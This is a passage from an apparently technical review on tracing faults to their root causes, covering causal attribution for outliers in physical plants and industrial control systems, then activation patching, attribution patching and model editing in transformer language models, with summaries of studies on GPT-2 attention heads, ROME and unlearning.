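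*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated gradients to noise terms because the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, whereas exact Shapley values become intractable beyond some tens of variables. The paper also gives each arrow its own noise. In a computer network, the fault may be a router between two healthy servers, and a method that scores only the servers cannot identify it. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a wider range of nonlinear equations, but it still needs a known graph with no hidden common causes.

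Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate their version with a hypothetical shopping website whose web service responds very slowly to one customer. The shipping, buying and database services are slow too. The method assigns 58% of the blame to the web service, 40% to the database, and 1% each to shipping and buying, which are slow only because they wait for the database.

Their measure gives more weight to rare events. If an alarm goes off only when several independent conditions coincide, each condition contributes $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability. A condition that holds half the time contributes 0.7, and one that holds once in 1,000 cases contributes 6.9. This often matches what people mean by a cause, but it can mislead anyone looking for the easiest repair. A bad design that is present every day contributes almost nothing, even if changing it would have prevented the failure.

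### Tests on simulated faults

Janzing and colleagues compared conditional with unconditional scores on 190 random graphs of 18 variables each. Each variable had a 15% chance of receiving an artificial disturbance. They learned the normal relationships from 2,000 observations, then flagged every variable whose score exceeded a threshold. On average, conditional scores were better at separating the disturbed variables from the rest at every strength of disturbance. In the graph they examined most closely, the advantage was already clear when the disturbance was twice the standard deviation of the noise.

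Budhathoki and colleagues tested the Shapley version on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations. They disturbed one to five noise terms upstream of a target, by 3 to 5 standard deviations each, and used the method to rank the causes. Across 10,000 such cases, it ranked the true causes higher than a simple ranking by standard deviations did, whether they considered only the top-ranked cause or the top ten.

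Both experiments favor the method because the simulated fault is a disturbed noise term, which is the kind of fault the method is designed to find. In the second experiment, the fitted equations also had the same linear form as the true ones. The results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether a real plant meets those assumptions. The hardest one to meet is that the causal graph is correct.

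### When the graph is wrong or missing

If an engineer leaves out the arrow from the temperature reading to the airflow, the airflow has no parents, so its conditional score equals its ordinary score and it looks like a second root cause. A reversed arrow is worse. Someone who believed that $Y$ causes $X$ in the earlier example would expect $X$ to be about 1.5 when $Y = 3$, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The actual value of 2 would look ordinary, and only $Y$ would look like a root cause.

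When Budhathoki and colleagues deleted 10%, 20% and 40% of the arrows from their graphs, the rankings got steadily worse, though never worse than the simple ranking by standard deviations. They warn against generalizing from this result because a model can be wrong in too many other ways. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) studied a related method that explains changes in business figures such as revenue. In their simulations, the method failed when the graph had missing or incorrect arrows. With about 30 observations, it was unreliable even when the graph was right.

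Causal discovery tries to learn the graph from data. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain why a forecasting model sometimes makes large errors. The algorithm learns a graph of the inputs, the forecast quantity and the error, then attributes the error to noise terms as Budhathoki and colleagues do.

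In their main simulation, $X_1$ and $X_3$ influence $X_2$, which influences the forecast target. They added a large disturbance to $X_1$ and repeated the test 50 times. Five other methods, including LIME and a variant of integrated gradients, almost never ranked $X_1$ first. Most attributed the fault to $X_2$, because $X_2$ alone is enough to forecast the target. The method with the learned graph correctly identified $X_1$.

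Yokoyama and colleagues also found that, even with the correct graph, the method performs poorly when the disturbance is smaller than the average size of the normal noise, or when the disturbed variable has almost no effect on the target. In the second case, the variable hardly counts as a root cause.

Yokoyama and colleagues then tested wrong graphs by adding one, two or three false arrows. Accuracy was about 66% for the smallest disturbance and 99% for the largest, regardless of the number of false arrows. This is limited evidence that the method tolerates wrong graphs. As long as the graph has no loops and keeps all the true arrows, a false parent adds no information once the true parents are known, so a regression with enough data gives it a weight near zero. Missing and reversed arrows are more harmful, but this experiment did not include them.

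Their method also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones. Rain breaks this assumption in the river example because it raises all the flows together, which distorts any estimate of how one affects another. Budhathoki and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the regression with the physical assumption that most of the water passing an upstream station also reaches the next one. An engineer who knows the plant can often supply such equations.

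Other researchers try to do without most of this knowledge. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) points out that the counterfactual approach needs both a graph and its equations, and that it applies those equations to extreme values, where there is little data to fit them. A later version (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers often have only a single observation of the failure.

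Orchard and colleagues prove that an anomaly with a small score is unlikely to cause one with a larger score if the graph is a polytree, meaning that at most one path connects any two variables when the direction of the arrows is ignored. A technician can then use ordinary outlier scores alone to look for a variable that scores far above all its parents. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) uses the same reasoning to test a proposed graph, which is probably wrong if variables that are not root causes often score far above their supposed parents. The polytree condition is restrictive, though. The ventilation unit doesn't meet it, because the controller affects the room temperature through both the valve and the damper.

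The unit also contains a feedback loop, which most of these methods exclude. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) presents a method that allows loops and does not need to know the graph. From one anomalous observation, it produces a shortlist that contains the root cause and any of its parents that lie on a loop with it. For the broken sensor, the shortlist would contain the temperature reading and the room temperature, if both were measured. The method requires linear equations, a strong disturbance, and every equation except the one at the fault to work as usual. A 2025 version of the paper justifies the last requirement by arguing that every variable could otherwise count as a root cause.

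### Smearing in process monitoring

Engineers who monitor chemical plants have an older name, smearing, for blame that falls on healthy sensors. Like the detectors that Takeishi and Kawahara warn about, theirs reconstruct normal observations, but with a linear model. The alarm signal is the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the closest normal pattern, and a contribution plot shows each sensor's share of that sum.

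Suppose a unit normally has $A = 2T$ and a valve deviation of $V = T/2$. Everything is normal except that the airflow sensor reads 21 too high, so the readings are $T = 0$, $A = 21$ and $V = 0$. The closest normal pattern is $T = 8$, $A = 16$ and $V = 4$. The model has spread the error of one sensor over all three:

| Sensor | Reading | Closest normal pattern | Squared difference | Drop in the sum if only this reading is replaced |
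|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 8 | 64 | 79 |
| Airflow (faulty) | 21 | 16 | 25 | 105 |
| Valve | 0 | 4 | 16 | 17 |

The contribution plot blames the temperature sensor, which is working perfectly.

The last column shows a remedy, the reconstruction-based contribution. For each sensor, it measures how far the sum would fall if that sensor's reading were replaced with the value that best fits the others. Replacing the airflow reading removes the whole sum of 105, and no other replacement could remove more. So when exactly one reading is wrong and the others fit the normal pattern, the faulty sensor always ranks first or ties for first.

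The guarantee no longer holds when the fault spreads through the plant. If the controller acts on a broken temperature sensor's output, the readings might be $T = 3$, $A = 6$ and $V = 1.5$. These fit the normal pattern exactly, so the sum to be divided is zero.

### Attribution on industrial plants

Many recent detectors use neural networks instead of the linear model, but the usual way to explain their alarms is still to rank components by prediction error. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested this method on industrial control systems (ICS), the networks of sensors and controllers that run plants. They used 67 manipulations from staged attacks on two water systems in Singapore and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. Each manipulation overrode the value of a sensor or an actuator, such as a valve or pump, and the rest of the plant responded.

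The correct answer is certain in such a test, which is rare for natural faults. Earlier work had reported that a short list of the largest errors identified the component in eight of ten attacks. With more attacks and more detectors, the results were much worse:

| Detector | Manipulated component ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% |
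| LSTM network | 24% | 66% |
| GRU network | 30% | 72% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |

The first two detectors model each component separately. Fung and colleagues think this makes them especially likely to flag components that are only responding to the manipulation.

They also tried SHAP and other attribution methods, which did worse than the ranking by error at the moment of the alarm. Timing was a large part of the reason. In one attack on a water plant, a false chemical reading shut down a purification stage, but the detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, after many other readings had drifted in response. Very early alarms were also a problem, because the 50 seconds of data that the detector used were mostly from before the attack.

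Fung and colleagues found that attributions improved when the data window began exactly at the start of the attack. Their measure was the manipulated component's average position in the list, as a fraction of the list's length. For a method called LEMNA on the convolutional network, it improved from 0.246 to 0.112, and the other two networks showed similar gains. This qualifies the advice to trust the earliest anomalous observations, because an attribution can also come too early. Aligning the window with the attack is hard during an incident, when nobody knows the start time, but it could help an investigation afterward.

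This kind of accuracy matters to the people who would use the results. Fung and colleagues asked seven operators to rate hypothetical explanations from 1 to 5. A list of five components that missed the manipulated one 10% of the time averaged 4.14. A list of the same length that missed it 50% of the time averaged 1.57, below the 2.43 for showing all 34 components.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on SWaT, one of the same water plants. For each sensor, the method finds the three periods of normal operation when all the other sensors' readings were closest to their current ones. It then swaps in the sensor's values from those periods and measures how far the anomaly score falls. The better of the paper's two versions ranked an average of 54% of the manipulated components in the top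 three, compared with 39% for the best competing method and 6% for a standard version of SHAP. For 14 of the 36 attacks, it ranked none of them in the top three.

The method still has the problem of symptoms, because "all the other sensors" includes those downstream. In the example with $Y = X + N$, $X$ is only 0.71 standard deviations from what $Y$ predicts, while $Y$ is 1 standard deviation from what $X$ predicts. Conditioning each variable on the other makes the symptom look more abnormal than the cause. In the ventilation unit, a temperature deviation of 3 is expected alongside an airflow deviation of 6, and vice versa. If the normal records include such a pair, swapping either value changes nothing and both sensors get a score of zero. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by conditioning only on parents, since whether a value is likely given its effects is irrelevant to where the fault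 began.

The gains on SWaT are still real, and the staged attacks may explain them. A forged reading often stops matching the sensors around it, so comparing it with all of them will expose it. A fault that the controller has already spread through the plant would be harder to find this way. Longer data windows, which give effects more time to accumulate, did hurt the method. The share in the top three fell from 59% with windows of 5 time steps to 29% with windows of 500.

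Causal methods did not do better in the same comparison. RCD and CIRCA, developed for online services, never placed a manipulated component in the top three, and a third causal method, AERCA, reached 29%. These methods were either built for other systems or had to learn the plant's causal structure from data. Mishra and colleagues did not test the more favorable case, in which engineers draw the graph from the plant's piping and control diagrams and compare each sensor only with its parents.

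## What does activation patching measure inside a network?

Tracing a fault through a neural network avoids two difficulties of tracing one through a physical plant. Engineers know the network's causal graph exactly, because the program that runs it specifies which values feed into which. They can also observe counterfactuals by running the same input again with one internal value changed. Activation patching does this by replacing an activation in one run with its value from another run and recording how the output changes.

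Activation patching alone may not settle which part of a network caused a failure, because there are two ways to patch a component, and they can give completely different results for how much it matters.

### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the standard design, a series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

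Heads and MLPs add to a token's vector instead of replacing it:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is the combined output of that layer's heads, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, with higher logits for more probable tokens.

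Because of this sum, the stream carries the output of earlier components past each component to later layers, whatever that component does.

### From mediation analysis to patching

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly. It may also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may affect the disease too. This second effect of the drug is indirect, and aspirin is the mediator.

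*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language models in a case study of gender bias, with attention heads and neurons as the mediators.

After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, so the total effect, measured as a proportional increase, was $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. The indirect effect of one neuron is the effect of keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving the neuron the activation it has for "man". The direct effect is the effect of changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

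In a related test on GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Measuring neurons one at a time, however, missed most of their joint effect. Their separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same approach to study how a larger version of GPT-2 recalls facts. They ran each prompt three times:

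1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but set one vector back to its clean value. Later layers then compute as usual.

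Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Many later studies use a second prompt instead of noise. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". When they copied the layer-20 vector from "Tower" into the Colosseum run, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

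*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt can go in either direction, and that each direction provides different evidence. Restoring copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the correct answer comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Corrupting copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the correct answer disappears, the clean activation it replaced was necessary.

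### A cheaper approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slopes of the output:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_z Y \cdot (z' - z)$$

Here $Y$ is the output score, $z$ is a component's current activation, and $z'$ is its replacement. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component.

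Where the output is flat around the current activation, attribution patching estimates no effect, even if the full replacement would have a large one. Integrated gradients avoids this weakness by averaging slopes along a line. *AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching misses important components in real models when attention is saturated, so that small changes barely affect it, or when positive and negative effects cancel out.

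Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the main error in attribution patching is usually $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta = z' - z$ and $H$ describes how the slopes change. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. Their curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it, so earlier corrections based only on the component could not work well. Zhang and Wang divide the error term by the size of the estimate to flag unreliable scores. On a model with 8 billion parameters, correcting for curvature in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

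The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. A researcher can therefore screen a model with little compute and then patch the doubtful components exactly.

### Why restoring and corrupting disagree

Exact patching has a different problem, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyze in detail. Let $M$ be the component under study and $B$ the rest of the network, meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through $M$. Write $Y_{MB}$ for the output, with 1 for a clean state and 0 for a corrupted one. For example, $Y_{10}$ is the output when $M$ is clean and $B$ is corrupted. Four quantities follow:

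- The total effect is $TE = Y_{11} - Y_{00}$, the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.
- The pure indirect effect is $PIE = Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, the gain from restoring $M$.
- The natural indirect effect is $NIE = Y_{11} - Y_{01}$, the loss from corrupting $M$.
- The interaction is $INT = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$, the amount by which the effect of $M$ depends on the state of $B$.

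Subtracting the second from the third gives $NIE = PIE + INT$. (The names vary between papers. The indirect effects that Vig and colleagues and Meng and colleagues measured are PIEs in this terminology.)

Two simple cases show how much the measures can differ. In the first, the output is 1 only if both $M$ and $B$ are clean. In the second, the output is 1 if either is clean.

| | Both needed | Either suffices |
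|---|---|---|
| Both corrupted, $Y_{00}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Only $M$ clean, $Y_{10}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Only $B$ clean, $Y_{01}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both clean, $Y_{11}$ | 1 | 1 |
| PIE | 0 | 1 |
| NIE | 1 | 0 |
| INT | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a heating system warms a room only when the water is hot and the valve is open. If the water is cold and the valve is stuck shut, repairing only the valve doesn't warm the room, so the valve's PIE is 0. Shutting the valve in a working system makes the room cold, so its NIE is 1. Now suppose the building has two boilers and needs only one. If both have failed, repairing either one restores the heat, but switching one off in a working system changes nothing.

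The average of PIE and NIE is the Shapley value of $M$ in a game with $M$ and $B$ as the two players. It divides the credit fairly, but it is one half in both cases, so it no longer shows whether $M$ was essential or redundant.

### Two rankings of the same heads

The best-known test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The measure of success is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

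Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out most of the computation for this task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to steer attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads instead lower the correct name's score.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each corrupted prompt, three unrelated names replaced the original ones. The table shows some results, with ranks out of 144. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

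| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Detects repetition | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |

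Restoring L9H9 writes "Mary" directly into the output of a run that had lost it, so its PIE is large. Corrupting L9H9 in an otherwise clean run does little harm because most of the effect remains without it. Surprisingly, corrupting L9H6 makes the model slightly better at the task on average, even though L9H6 is a name mover.

L5H5 has the opposite pattern. It makes the model less likely to output "John", which helps only if the rest of the network is choosing between "John" and "Mary". Restoring it in a run on three other names barely helps.

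Each measure therefore misses a different group of heads. Four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. The nine heads that detect repetition, or supply information for detecting it, all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one does by PIE.

How much the rankings disagree depends heavily on the task. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, their correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 small. For the name task with three unrelated names, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. For a task about comparing years, it was 0.10 in the largest GPT-2.

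Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this by proving that three things limit the size of INT: how far the change of prompt moves $M$, how far it moves $B$, and how curved the later computation is. Similar prompts keep the first two small. If the later layers only add the two contributions, INT is zero however different the prompts are. The bound helps explain why Vig and colleagues found little interaction among heads when they changed only a pronoun.

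Researchers often benchmark patching methods on small transformers compiled from a known program, so that they can check the answer. INT was practically zero in 99 of 129 such models, so a method could do well on them and still fail on a trained language model.

### How redundancy hides causes

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident when they disabled all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers suggest that this robustness may come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

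A search that corrupts one component at a time will underestimate any cause that has a backup, including when the behavior is a failure. When two mechanisms can each produce a bad output, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so neither appears to contribute. Neither meets the usual definition of a root cause, because preventing the failure would have required correcting both.

Restoring components can reveal some redundant causes, as the second column of the two-case table shows, but not all. If a backup was silent in the clean run, copying its clean activation into the corrupted run adds nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component as long as the main mechanism is intact. No score based only on that component's activation, its slope or the effect of removing it can separate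 the two.

Their solution is to remove the main components first and then look for heads whose effect has grown. For the name task, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The method helps once an investigator has found the main mechanism, but it can't identify that mechanism.

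Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on. They studied how four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. They gradually weakened these neurons' signal and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded roughly linearly. A backup that switches on should show no response until the signal falls below some level, and then a jump.

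Most of these 68 were counterweights, which oppose the main signal even in the intact model. When that signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, so the network appears to have repaired itself. L11H2, a backup head in the name task, fits this description. Corrupting it in the intact model improves performance by 0.36, but once the name movers are gone, it helps by 0.24.

If this account holds more widely, it should help fault searches, because a counterweight has a measurable effect before anything breaks. The evidence so far comes from one true-or-false task and from the name task, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern.

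### What the comparison prompt can reveal

Patching can only find components that respond differently to the two prompts being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian locates those that process the language. Neither comparison would find a component that only detects that the answer should be a place, since that is true of all three prompts.

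In the name task, changing only the corrupted prompt changes which heads appear important. L5H5 has the second-highest NIE in the model when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, but it drops out of the top 26, along with the three other heads of its type, when the prompt swaps the two original names. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so corrupting a head that detects repetition changes little.

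The comparison prompt has the same role as the baseline in feature attribution, and it can hide a fault in the same way. If a technician compared the ventilation unit with a record from a day when the temperature sensor was also broken, the sensor would not stand out. Similarly, if bad training data has damaged a component of a language model so that it malfunctions on both prompts, its activation could be equally wrong in both runs, and patching it from one run into the other would have no effect. To find the fault, an investigator would need a prompt that the component handles correctly, or an undamaged version of the model.

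A good comparison therefore depends on a guess about the cause. If a model gives dangerous advice in response to a long prompt, removing one suspicious sentence shows whether that sentence matters and which components respond to it. Replacing the whole prompt makes the results hard to interpret because so much changes at once, and it is likely to increase interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration and a wider range of prompts for confirming that an explanation is complete.

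### Components that only pass a signal on

Restoring a component can have a large effect even if the component did nothing important to the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the correct answer, because its saved activation comes from a run in which the early head worked. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted. A researcher who only restored components would find the neuron and miss the head.

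In the extreme case, restoring the final token's vector after the last layer always recovers the whole output, whatever went wrong earlier. Meng and colleagues accordingly describe the strong effects they found just before the prediction as unsurprising. They were more interested in the earlier site at the last token of the subject.

They also checked whether that early site produced the effect on its own. They restored vectors as before but froze the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had mattered mainly as input to the middle-layer MLPs. Vectors in higher layers kept most of their effect.

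Path patching makes this kind of check more general by changing a component's output only along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues used it to work backward through the name task. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on until they reached the heads that detect repetition. This is similar to tracing the ventilation fault from the airflow back to the temperature sensor.

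Even a complete path is of limited use in finding a fault. In these experiments, the researcher causes the deviation by changing the prompt, so every affected component is downstream of that change. Patching shows which components carry the effect of the change to the output. It does not show whether the model was wrong to respond that way, or which part of its training or weights is responsible. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws this distinction by scoring the flow of signals separately from the parameters that produce them.

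### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that INT is useful information about how a component works, and they do not recommend removing it from the results. A ranking by PIE alone would lose the repetition-detecting heads, which the model needs. A strongly negative INT suggests that the rest of the network can compensate for the component, and a positive INT with a PIE near zero suggests that the component matters only in combination with others. A large INT of either sign is a warning that the result depends on the prompt and that a simple ranking may miss something.

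This advice is practical because measuring INT only requires patching in both directions. For GPT-2 small, that takes two runs for each of the 144 heads plus the clean and corrupted runs, or 290 runs per pair of prompts.

However, the sign of INT doesn't show which other components are involved. Three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers have a negative INT, yet their effect hardly changes when the name movers are removed. Another backup, L10H2, has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 without them. Finding such relationships requires patching components together. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is few enough to test, but the number of larger groups grows too quickly to test them all.

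The INT values were also easier to interpret here than they would be in a new investigation, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do and Vaidyanathan and colleagues could compare the values with those known roles. Such values would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread over many components.

PIE also varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the magnitude of its mean for 22 of the 26 heads. A head's role in a particular failure may therefore differ from its average role, so an investigator explaining that failure should patch in both directions on the prompt where it occurred.

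## Does the component that patching finds tell us where to repair the model?

The component that patching finds is not reliably the one to repair. Patching shows where a signal affects the output, but the weights that produce the signal may be in another component, and changing a third component may be enough to correct the behavior. Suppose the temperature sensor in a ventilation unit reads 2°C too low, so the room gets too warm. The extra heat enters through the hot-water valve, but the fault is in the sensor. A technician can still correct the room temperature by lowering the setpoint by 2°C, even though the setpoint was correct.

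Research on editing facts in language models made this difference clear.

### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to MLPs in the early and middle layers, and used this result to decide where to edit. Their method, ROME, rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory. A vector $k$ that represents the subject retrieves a vector $v$ that represents the information the model stores about it, so $Wk = v$. ROME searches for a new vector $v^*$ that makes the model give the desired answer, then changes $W$ so that $k$ retrieves $v^*$ instead.

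If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used 652 facts that the model completed correctly, such as the Autonomous University of Madrid being in Spain. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs around each layer and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. They then used ROME at nine different layers to insert a false answer, such as Sweden, and scored each edit as

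$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

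These percentages make the case against tracing look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably explained so much mainly because edits at the last layer worked less well.

Other tests by Hase and colleagues are more convincing. They tried four editing methods and five goals: inserting a false answer, reproducing the answer the model gave when its input was noisy, erasing the fact, strengthening it, and forcing the correct answer from a noisy input. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance. Adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, though much of the variance remained unexplained. Tracing was most useful for forcing the correct answer from a noisy input, which is almost the same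 task as tracing. The main result also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, for paraphrased prompts, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This is plausible because ROME searches for any vector that produces the new answer, whether or not the edited layer supplied the old one. But they also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters.

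They think tracing does show where a model's activations carry a fact, but that this is a different question from where to intervene.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing with editing in newer models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On average, both pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. In the model LLaDA, layers with larger tracing effects were also better to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another model, Dream, the two patterns diverged. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by measuring edit success directly.

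Park and Jo's result for LLaDA is compatible with the earlier one because they compared layers after averaging over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer. Tracing can indicate a good region for editing a typical fact without showing which layer suits a particular fact, which is what someone repairing a specific failure needs to know.

### What a successful repair proves

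Conversely, a successful repair is also weak evidence of where a behavior is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a fixed direction to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful.

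Wang and Veitch first confirmed that this simple edit worked much better on the selected heads than on random sets of 16. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as an edit trained without being restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads they chose at random, 5 were just as effective. The selected heads had seemed better mainly because the simple edit suited them.

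A successful repair therefore shows that a component can influence the behavior, but not that the behavior originated there. Wang and Veitch tested only one model and one behavior, but a single clear counterexample makes the inference unsafe.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that location does matter if the repair has to be robust. They distinguish components that look up a fact from components that extract the answer and put it in the required format. Methods that measure only effects on the output tend to favor the extraction components.

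In their main experiment, they edited three models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a different sport. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned either those layers or the components that causal tracing had selected, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal.

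When Guo and colleagues rephrased the questions as multiple choice, only the edits to the lookup layers still worked well. Accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher with these edits than with any other way of choosing components. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes, then tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. In the models edited at the traced components, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from early layers.

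The traced edits changed the answer but left much of the old knowledge in place. Lowering the setpoint in the ventilation unit has the same weakness. It corrects the room temperature, but a frost alarm connected to the same sensor still receives the wrong reading.

The retraining result comes from one task, because in the others the edited models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components Guo and colleagues had changed. Finding the lookup layers took manual analysis, and the classifiers worked only because there were just three possible sports. For more varied facts, Guo and colleagues used path patching to find the MLPs that supply the extraction components. Edits there were also more robust to rephrasing, which supports their view that a location's usefulness depends on how one finds it.

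### Moving weights instead of activations

Weight patching is a way to find the weights that produce a signal. It compares a base model with a specialized version of it, and copies weights from the specialized model into the base model. A toy case with two components shows how this differs from copying activations.

Fine-tuning changes component 1's output from 0 to 1. Component 2 multiplies its input by 3 both before and after fine-tuning, so the base model outputs 0 and the tuned model outputs 3.

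| Copied from the tuned model into the base model | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Component 1's activation | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Component 2's activation | 3 |
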